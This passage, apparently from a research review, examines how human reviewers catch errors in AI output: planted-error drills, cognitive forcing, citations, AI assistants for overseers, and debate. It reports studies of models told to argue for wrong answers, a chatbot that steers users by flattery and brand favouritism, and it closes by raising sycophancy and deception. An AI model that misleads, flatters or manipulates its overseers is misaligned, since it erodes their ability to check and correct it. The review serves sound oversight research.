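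Easy errors make it harder to measure differences between overseers reliably. As the screeners at Buser's airport caught more of the planted threats, their scores bunched together near the top, and the number of planted threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found the same problem among 333 screeners of cabin bags. Nearly all of them caught most of the threats, and even seven months of scores weren't enough to distinguish them reliably. Among screeners of checked bags, who saw harder images, one month of scores was enough to reach 0.7.

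A drill also needs correct outputs so that it can count false alarms. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, one screener never flagged a cabin bag without a planted threat, while another flagged 19% of them. A reviewer can therefore score well partly by objecting often. Some systems for checked baggage also show images of harmless bags, which gives a proper false alarm rate. An employer testing people who review AI outputs could include outputs already verified as correct, or have a colleague check the outputs each reviewer rejects.

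### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Lijo warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is, citing Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026). In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, they tested five language models as reviewers of code with planted bugs and of real code changes. Each model's score, from 0 to 1, combined the share of bugs it found with the share of its reports that were correct. The best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones.

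Much of that gap probably has causes other than the planting. The changes with planted bugs had a median length of five lines, compared with 117 for the real changes. The real changes were also bug fixes, and Kumar and colleagues treated the lines that a fix had removed or changed as the location of the bug. A model may therefore have lost marks for finding nothing wrong with a good fix. The same model scored 0.364 on a separate set of 50 real changes, for which people had selected the problems a reviewer should find. That is still less than half its score on planted bugs, but the two sets differ in other ways. The results also come from AI reviewers, and people may find different kinds of bugs difficult.

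Airports provide better evidence about people. Screeners there say they sometimes recognise a planted threat because it looks artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged 34% of them unrealistic in some way. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it.

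This had little effect on overall detection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same images to 83 other screeners and estimated that a threat lying at an odd angle was 6.5 percentage points easier to catch. Only about one image in six had this flaw, so it raised the overall detection rate by just 1 point. Simple bags had a much larger effect, as the detection rate was about 10 points lower when the researchers left them out. An employer should therefore worry more about planting errors that are too easy than about ones that look fake.

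Errors planted in text can also be easier to catch because of how they were made. One of Lijo's methods replaced a company's figure with another company's figure from the same brief, which left the same number in two places. The AI reviewer caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds. But planted errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones, because a model told to mislead may argue for a wrong answer more cleverly than a model that has made a mistake.

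Reviewers may also learn to look for the kinds of errors that are planted. If every planted bug in a shop's code loses a cent from the instalments, programmers will learn to add them up, and their scores will rise even if they catch no more bugs of other kinds. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, people looked for two different letters, and planting one of them mainly helped them find that letter. In an older experiment that Chen and Howe describe, a water bottle that appeared in 44% of the images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Varying the planted errors helps, but it may not be enough. The airport in Buser's study used about 1,000 images in each of its two collections and replaced at least a tenth of them every year, but its screeners may still have become familiar with the images.

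An employer can make planted errors more realistic by copying mistakes the AI has made. But these will only be mistakes that somebody noticed, so they leave out the kind that reviewers are worst at catching. Coney also recommends auditing AI output to find the errors that reviewers missed. An audit will find few of these if the AI is rarely wrong, but the next drill can include errors like the ones it finds.

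## Changing how AI output is presented and checked

If a drill shows that reviewers miss too many errors, their employer can train them or change the task. For example, the screen might hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has given their own, or show the AI's confidence, reasons or sources next to the answer. Some of these changes make people follow wrong advice less often, but people may then follow good advice less often too. A source that seems to support a wrong answer may also make the error harder to catch.

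### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts someone's quick judgement and makes them think before they can go on. Doctors used such steps, including checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis, before Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied them to work with AI in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and, for each one, had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrate.

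The experiment had three forcing designs. In the first, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was low.

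| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong advice, but on meals where the AI was wrong, these people still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ clearly, so the experiment doesn't show whether deciding first works better than waiting. Showing the AI's confidence made no clear difference. On a stricter measure that also counted the choice of replacement, the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

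Overall accuracy hardly changed because people also followed good advice less often. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. This looks partly like a shift in criterion, but the catch rate rose by more than the false alarm rate. By a rough calculation, $d'$ rose from about 0.2 to about 0.5. Both values are low, but the rise suggests that forcing made people slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, as well as more suspicious.

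People tended to resist wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An employer who chooses a design by asking staff which they prefer may pick the wrong one. Forcing also helped some people more than others. The share who got the whole answer right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the rest, an increase that could be due to chance.

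Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. Deciding first also depends on people having a reasonable answer of their own, and a pause would not have taught Beck's participants the rules of emissions accounting.

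### Asking questions about a plan

When the AI's output is a ten-page report, a reviewer can't easily reach their own answer before seeing the AI's, because they would have to write the report themselves. Many AI tools now write a plan before they start a long task, and Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried asking people questions about this plan after they had seen the AI's work.

In the experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a seeded error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving a final verdict, 45 people had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another 50 had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group of 59 answered both questions, and a control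 group of 60 just clicked a button to proceed.

Over-reliance was lowest in the group asked about assumptions and highest in the group asked what would happen if a step failed. Only the difference between those two groups was significant, so no group did significantly better than the control group. Under-reliance was highest in the control group and lowest in the assumptions group, but none of those differences was significant. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance, but the evidence better supports the narrower claim that it led to less over-reliance than the question about a failed step.

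A second analysis, which adjusted for the task and participants' traits, reverses the order of the groups, with an accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the control group. This analysis probably predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones, because it also shows people doing better on the flawed plans, while the raw results show them doing worse. If so, it would favour the assumptions question, but the difference from the control group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.33).

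Participants found the two questions together more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance. Extra thinking seems to help only if it leads people to the error. Someone reviewing the instalment function might find the bug by asking what the code assumes, since it assumes every amount divides evenly. They could easily miss it if they asked what would happen if the division step failed.

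### When an explanation helps

Cognitive forcing makes reviewing take more effort. Explanations can make it take less, but many experiments have found that they leave over-reliance unchanged or make it worse. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that this happens because checking most of those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task without the AI. For instance, to check an AI's explanation of why a passage supports an answer, someone has to read the passage, and by then they could have answered the question themselves.

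In this view, people weigh the cost of checking against its benefit, though not always consciously. A simple version of the idea is that a person checks when

$$p \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the AI is wrong, $L$ is what a missed error would cost the person checking, and $C$ is the effort of the cheapest reliable check. Doing the whole task from scratch is one such check. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it offers a cheaper one.

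Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations didn't change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On hard mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced over-reliance. Explanations helped more when they were easier to understand. Over-reliance also fell when people could earn more for a correct answer, unlike in Beck's experiment, where few people could win the bonus.

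The inequality also shows why checking gets harder to sustain as AI improves. If the error rate falls from one output in 20 to one in 100, a check has to take a fifth of the effort to be equally worthwhile to the person doing it. For the instalment function, a paragraph about how the code handles rounding wouldn't help much, because the programmer would have to read the code to confirm it. A table of sample bills with their instalments and totals would let her spot 99.99 in seconds, if it included amounts that don't divide evenly.

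### Different tasks, different aids

The kind of explanation that works in one task may fail in another. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several aids on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes, and on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

In the first of three studies, 27 people solved puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and stayed about the same (49%) when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In the second study, 100 people solved puzzles in five groups of 20. Accuracy was 25% without AI and between 54% and 61% with it, but no aid clearly improved accuracy over the AI's answer alone. When the AI was wrong,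 people who saw its estimated probability for each option found the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 16% for people who read an explanation by a language model. The differences across the groups on this measure were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

In the third study, 80 people answered LSAT questions in four groups of 20, with an AI that was right on six questions out of ten.

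| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones, so they did more than change how readily people accepted the AI's answers. Only the group that read the explanations beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, and even that group corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

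The effort of checking could explain why the tasks differed. A reader can compare a written argument with the wording of an LSAT question, while a written description of shapes may be as hard to follow as the puzzle itself. But Cohen and colleagues did not measure that effort, and it doesn't obviously explain why the experts' explanations did less well. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, with only 20 people in each group. The result contrasts with those of Jones and colleagues, but they instructed their model to defend an assigned answer, which may have made its errors more persuasive.

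People did not make good use of the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the final answers to the puzzles would have been if the AI's answer had been accepted whenever its top option was well ahead of the next, and the person's answer kept otherwise. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. But this rule would have corrected only 31% of the AI's errors, while people corrected 38% without it. The gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers, so the rule would not have helped an employer who wanted to catch more errors.

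### Citations and wrong answers

Citations should make AI output easier to check, because the reviewer can look at the source instead of researching the whole question. There is some evidence that they help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when its responses listed sources. A study of physicians suggests that the benefit depends on the source's apparent content.

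In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a system in which a language model searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer. The physicians rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

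Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain could have come from taking a second look.

Physicians' responses to CORA's advice varied greatly with how they had rated its sources.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA's answer | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
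| Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong one of their own | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians were very good at resisting wrong advice when the sources looked irrelevant or inadequate. When a source seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues think physicians often failed to notice when a passage covered the right disease and drug but lacked the fact needed to answer the question.

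These figures don't show that the citations caused the physicians to give in. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, and the physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already partly persuaded may have been more likely to see support in the text. Wrong answers that seem to have support may also be more plausible to begin with. Because CORA was rarely wrong when the physician was right, the lower row of the table is based on only 48 decisions.

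Still, a source that appears to support an answer probably has some influence, since it is usually a good reason to accept the answer. Among the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians saw support in at least one source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Someone who trusts every answer with apparent support will therefore usually be right, but will miss the errors that appear supported. People may also trust an answer more just because it has a citation. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which even random citations increased people's trust in a model's answers.

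Cognitive forcing did not solve the problem, even though every physician in the study had decided first and then had to examine each source. They might have done even worse without those steps, but the study had no comparison group that skipped them.

Another option, proposed by the computer scientist Tim Miller, is to give evidence for and against every possible answer instead of recommending one. A reviewer would then see the passage that seems to support a wrong answer next to the evidence for the right one. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that warn users when a search has found little, or that distinguish sources that prove an answer from sources merely on the same subject.

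### Compared with training

Redesigning a task can take up more time than a course, because it adds time whenever people do the task. A 30-second wait before each of 50 outputs takes 25 minutes a day, or about 90 hours over a working year. Deciding before seeing the AI's output can take much longer, and if the reviewer has to redo all the work, there is little point in using the AI. An employer can save time by requiring reviewers to make only part of the decision first. The programmer could list the amounts she wants to test before seeing the assistant's code, which takes a minute and makes it less likely that the assistant's choice of tests will limit hers.

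Redesign has the advantage of not relying on memory. A new employee sees the same delay or question as one who took a course last year, and deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't require knowing where the current model fails. But people may learn to click through a prompt they see 50 times a day. Research on security warnings, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues review, has found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings, though varying their appearance slows the decline. The forcing experiments with meals and plans lasted an hour or less, so they don't show whether the benefit would last through months of use.

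*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) proposes another test of durability, in which an AI becomes less reliable partway through an experiment. This would show how much people's performance drops with different interfaces and how well it recovers. The paper also warns that a forcing function may look protective only because it discourages people from using the AI, even when the AI could correct their mistakes.

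The benefit of deciding first may disappear with the aid. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each fact about nutrition came up in three questions: one before any help, one with help, and one after it. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved between the first question and the last:

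$$\text{learning} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

In an experiment with 268 people, deciding first and then seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation improved the answers people gave with its help. But their learning averaged only 0.12, compared with 0.16 for people who had no AI and were told only whether they were right. (When a person's score fell, the researchers calculated learning by dividing the change by the earlier score.) The difference between the groups could be due to chance, so people apparently learned nothing extra from the AI.

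In another experiment, the AI gave an explanation but no recommendation. For example, it told people that avocados are high in fat and left them to work out which meal to choose. This improved their answers at the time and raised learning to 0.34, compared with 0.14 without AI. Gajos and Mamykina got similar results when they repeated the experiment. People seem to learn more when they have to use the information to decide for themselves.

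These experiments measured knowledge of nutrition, and only within a session that typically lasted about six minutes. The AI was always right, so the experiments don't show whether people would catch more errors afterwards. But knowing the subject does help people catch errors, so an explanation without a recommendation could work as both a redesign and a form of training. People might also learn from a wrong explanation.

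There is little direct evidence on whether training or redesign works better. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which steps imposed at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common errors of judgement. Explaining automation bias to pilots has also had poor results. But the medical studies did not test the more promising kind of training, which is practice on faulty output.

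The experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues seems to be the closest test of the two together. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Some participants had a briefing on such tactics beforehand, while others got a warning from separate software when it detected one. Half of the groups with either kind of help also had to write a response, a form of cognitive forcing.

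Participants without help followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot was steering them towards. Warnings in the moment cut this to 53.7%, the only significant reduction. Warnings combined with a written response resulted in 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. The briefing did not significantly reduce compliance, with or without the written response. Each group had about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, and a briefing is a weak form of training.

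A redesign may also need training to work. In Mozannar's traffic-light task, advice about when to trust the AI seemed to need it. Nobody seems to have run a proper test, which would randomly assign reviewers to practise on faulty output, use a redesigned task, do both or do neither. It would then measure their catch and false alarm rates, and measure them again after removing the redesign.

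## Giving overseers an AI assistant

Practice and a better interface do little to help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge the work. A programmer who doesn't know the tax rules for instalment sales can't tell whether code applies them correctly, however long she reads it. Reviewers will be in this position more often as AI improves. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave 952 questions on subjects such as science, long documents and deception to people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The model got 68.9% right, while the people got 49.9% right even when several people's answers were combined by majority vote.

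Researchers have proposed giving the overseer a second AI that helps to check the first. They call this *scalable oversight* or *amplified oversight*, and they hope it will let people supervise AI that can do more than they can. In the instalment case, an assistant might report that when the code splits 100 euros over three months, the payments add up to 99.99. The programmer can confirm this in seconds, even if she would never have thought to test it. But if the assistant only reports that the code is fine, she has no evidence that either AI is right, and she now has to oversee both.

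### Knowing the answer or accepting the AI's

In an early experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) later examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On the factual exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average than people who answered incorrectly (4.5 against 5.6), and participants did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. People may also have sent more messages when a question was hard, so the transcripts don't rule out that questioning the model helped.

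This strategy works well for a while. Suppose an AI gets 70 of 100 two-choice questions right, and a person knows the answers to 40 of them. If the AI is as likely to err on those 40 as on the others, it gets 12 of them wrong. The person corrects the 12 and accepts the AI's answers to the other 60, of which 42 are right. Together they get 82 right, while either would get about 70 alone. They have caught 12 of the AI's 30 errors, and in general

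$$\text{catch rate} = P(\text{person knows the answer} \mid \text{AI wrong})$$

Now suppose a better AI makes only ten errors, all on questions the person can't answer. The pair scores 90%, but the catch rate is zero and the person contributes nothing.

Recchia and colleagues also tested whether people could get past this limit by doing research. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first said how likely each option was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final probability. Half also had a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

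GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several took finding nothing against the answer as a sign that it was correct. The lists may not have been good enough to help. Experts who looked at the lists for GPT-4's wrong answers thought only 39% of the questions would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

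Finding nothing is a reason for confidence only if the search would probably have exposed an error. Let $s$ be the chance that a person's research exposes a wrong answer, and suppose it never casts doubt on a right one. Then, after a search that finds nothing,

$$\text{odds that the AI is right} = \frac{\text{odds before the search}}{1-s}$$

A surgeon who is 75% confident in an AI's answer, and who would expose four errors in five, can reasonably become 94% confident after checking the answer and finding no error. A layperson who starts with the same confidence but would expose only one error in ten should become only 77% confident.

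### An assistant can lower the catch rate

In an experiment on AI help with the judgement itself, Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items in six domains: facts, reasoning, values, bias, unsafe actions by AI agents, and deception. They chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that people would have errors to correct. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted.

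Without assistance, these panels were almost as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which was right on 65.3% of the items. But they made different mistakes. Only the panel was right on 12.7% of all items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

Pairing a model with the human panel would have helped more than pairing it with a second model. On the items Shi and colleagues kept for testing, a perfect choice between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have scored 74.9%, while a perfect choice between either model and the panel would have scored 78% or 79%. People who are no better than an AI can therefore still be worth consulting, because they make different mistakes.

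The assistants reduced this advantage. One, built on Sonnet, showed up to three possible answers with a short argument for each. It showed them in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in each, so that people wouldn't just pick the answer Sonnet rated most likely. The other, built on Gemini, split tasks into parts and left people only those in which it had low confidence.

| | No assistant | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
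|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Panels did better on the items the model got right, by 7.3 points with the candidate answers and 11.5 with the subtasks. These gains nearly offset or slightly exceeded the lost corrections, so overall accuracy barely changed. Similarly, when people judged whether a household robot should carry out a detailed plan, they accepted more of both the safe and the unsafe plans with either assistant.

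That looks like a change in criterion. A rough calculation from the averages, which ignores that some tasks had more than two possible answers, supports this for the subtasks, where $d'$ stays at about 0.4. With the candidate answers, $d'$ falls from about 0.4 to 0.2, so that assistant may also have made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones.

These comparisons are observational because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment. They also counted the model as wrong based on an answer it gave separately, which may have differed from the advice a person saw. On two of the tasks, the models could search the web when they answered alone, but the assistants couldn't. One of these tasks was a set of factual questions, on which panels with the candidate answers scored 26 points lower than panels without help. Bad advice from an assistant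 without web access probably explains much of that drop.

Still, the detailed results are consistent with people following the assistants. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a deception task, and 16% on a task about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Both are worse than chance. People couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so its argument must have been more persuasive, or the answer itself more tempting.

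The subtasks often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers. In one case about chatbot replies, a user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. Three people without help picked the reply the user had preferred. Three others saw the question split into parts, such as which reply took the user's concern more seriously, with Gemini's answers already filled in. Those answers favoured the other reply, and all three people chose it. People can mistake two or three prefilled steps for careful reasoning when the steps only repeat one opinion.

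Xu and colleagues had tried similar assistants a few months earlier, on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. People gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the second gain could be due to chance. Here, the help didn't clearly make people worse at correcting the model's errors, perhaps because the questions were so hard that people corrected few errors without it.

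Splitting up the task raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 on factual searches, but lowered it by 42 on graduate-level science. These figures are uncertain because the test had only 122 questions across eight sources. The subtasks didn't help on the deception tasks. The model would split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, with none about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

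### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can also do the searching and leave the judgement to the person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. The assistant broke a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, argued from them and gave a verdict. The researchers could show participants all of this or only some of it.

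On all 1,918 sentences, the AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, and people did better. Jain and colleagues therefore focused on these sentences and gave different groups different parts of the assistant's output.

| Shown to the person | Right when the AI's verdict was right | Right when the AI's verdict was wrong | $d'$ |
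|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.9 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.2 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 1.0 |

(The 45% is derived from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.) Seeing everything helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, despite several on-screen warnings that the material could mislead. The quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The $d'$ values, calculated from the same averages, suggest that the verdicts mostly changed how readily people agreed with the AI, while the quotations helped them tell true sentences from false ones.

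Jain and colleagues got their best result by accepting the AI's verdict where it was confident and leaving the rest to people who had the quotations. This method was right for 91.3% of the sentences, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. Some of the people with the quotations had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may account for part of the difference.

Dividing the work this way also requires an AI that is less confident when it is wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources of answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, choosing between the person and the AI scored 0.3 points lower on average than always using whichever was better. On the deception tasks in Xu's experiment, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

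Quotations seem most useful when evidence is hard to find but easy to judge. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for such a task. A court can rule by default against someone who doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, but it must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes to review each case file, which averages 55 pages. The assistant suggests whether each requirement is met and highlights the lines or tables it relied on.

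In a randomised experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. The gains were largest for requirements that took a lot of searching. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the assistant's errors the students caught. But a law student who sees the highlighted date of a last payment can work out whether the claim came too late, whereas Recchia's freelancers could find pages about surgery and still not know what to conclude from them.

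### Judging a debate between AIs

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more ambitious kind of help called *debate*, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person who couldn't work out the answer alone decides which is right. Debate depends on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to expose. An overseer who would miss a flaw alone might recognise it once the opposing AI points it out.

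*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on little-known developments in science and technology. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only funded exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

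Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, where a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate improved accuracy on claims about COVID-19, by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser did not.

These are real gains, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. GPT-5.2, which Carro and colleagues used as one of their weaker AI judges, got 84.9% of the questions right before seeing any debate. An employer who trusted it would get more right answers from it than from a person who had read a debate. Debate is meant for cases where nobody has an AI they can trust, and even a modest improvement could be worth having in those cases.

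The comparison with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it would against real AI advice, because that adviser argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Real AI advice is usually right, so it is much harder to do better than simply accepting it. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-3.5 alone got 75% of the questions right. People who chatted with it got 69%, and people who also read its arguments for both answers got 73%. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with such a method than with the plain answer of a leading model that had not been assigned a side.

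Jain and colleagues also tested a debate condition, in which people saw two complete analyses of a sentence with opposite verdicts. This prevented over-reliance but also removed the benefit when the AI was right. Overall accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 67.3% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. People had about twice as much text to read as in any other condition and may have ignored it. The model also had not been trained to argue for both sides.

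Debate has limits even when judges read everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues (2025) simulated oversight in four games. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the AIs work together to reduce their disagreement to a simple point that someone can check. For example, if two AIs disagreed about the instalment code, they might agree that the answer depends on whether three payments add up to 100 euros. The programmer could then run the code instead of deciding which AI argued better.

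### What assisted overseers would need to learn

An overseer with an assistant can make two new mistakes. The programmer may stop looking when the assistant fails to mention a bug, or send back good code when it reports a bug that isn't there. The Berlin students who had experienced missed alarms became no better at catching wrong diagnoses, so a course would probably have to include both kinds of assistant failure. Some exercises would need an assistant that overlooks an error planted in the code, and others an assistant that objects to correct code.

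Trainees would also need to learn to recognise when they can't judge an answer, even with help. Recchia's freelancers had to give a probability for every question, and many leaned towards the AI because they had nothing else to go on. At work, they could pass the question to a surgeon or a lawyer. Jain's raters had an option for sentences they couldn't confidently assess, but the instructions asked them to avoid it, and the researchers scored it as a wrong answer. A course could reward trainees for using such an option when they can't judge the answer. They would then ask somebody who knows instead of accepting the AI's answer, an approach that doesn't fail as the AI improves, provided that somebody does know.

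Research is another teachable skill. Before searching, a trainee could write down what they would expect to find if the AI were wrong, and how likely they would be to recognise it. Someone who can't think of anything has a small $s$ and should gain little confidence from a search that finds nothing. GPT-4's lists of questions were meant to help with this and didn't, but people only had lists to follow, often poor ones, with no practice or feedback.

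Jain and colleagues come closest to showing the effect of practice. By a later round, their pool of raters had done more fact-checking, in this project and others, and accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. This wasn't a controlled trial of training, and the raters who kept returning may have been the more accurate ones. But the 7.6-point gain was larger than the gain from any form of assistance on the sentences where the AI was unsure.

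The assistants were also less useful to the practised raters. On those sentences, the quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and accuracy fell from 74.1% to 70.0% when raters saw the AI's full output and its confidence. Raters who know more have more correct answers that an assistant could lead them to change. Employers should therefore retest the assistant after training reviewers, because it may now make the reviewers less accurate. Jain and colleagues suggest building assistants that teach people to rate better, but they didn't test one.

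Debate judges may need their own training. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs, and suggests telling human judges about this. This is an odd thing to teach, because judges already favour the more persuasive side, and it would fail whenever the model's belief is false. Practice at finding and checking the one claim that both sides' arguments depend on seems more promising, because it gives judges evidence that doesn't come from either debater.

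Carro's experiment can't show whether judges improve with practice, since each judge saw only one debate. Jain, Recchia, Shi and Xu didn't compare trained overseers with untrained ones either. A fairly simple trial could give every judge 20 debates, tell a random half of the judges after each debate who was right, and then test both groups on new topics. The new topics matter because Carro and colleagues tested whether reading a debate helped judges with a related question on the same general topic, and the gain from 50.6% to 58.4% could easily have been chance.

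## Recognising sycophancy and deception

In a debate, the judge knows that one of the two AIs is defending a wrong answer, but most overseers get no such warning. They often start checking because an output conflicts with something they believe, as when a programmer expects three instalments to add up to 100 euros and sees 99.99. Sycophancy and deception both make such a conflict less likely.

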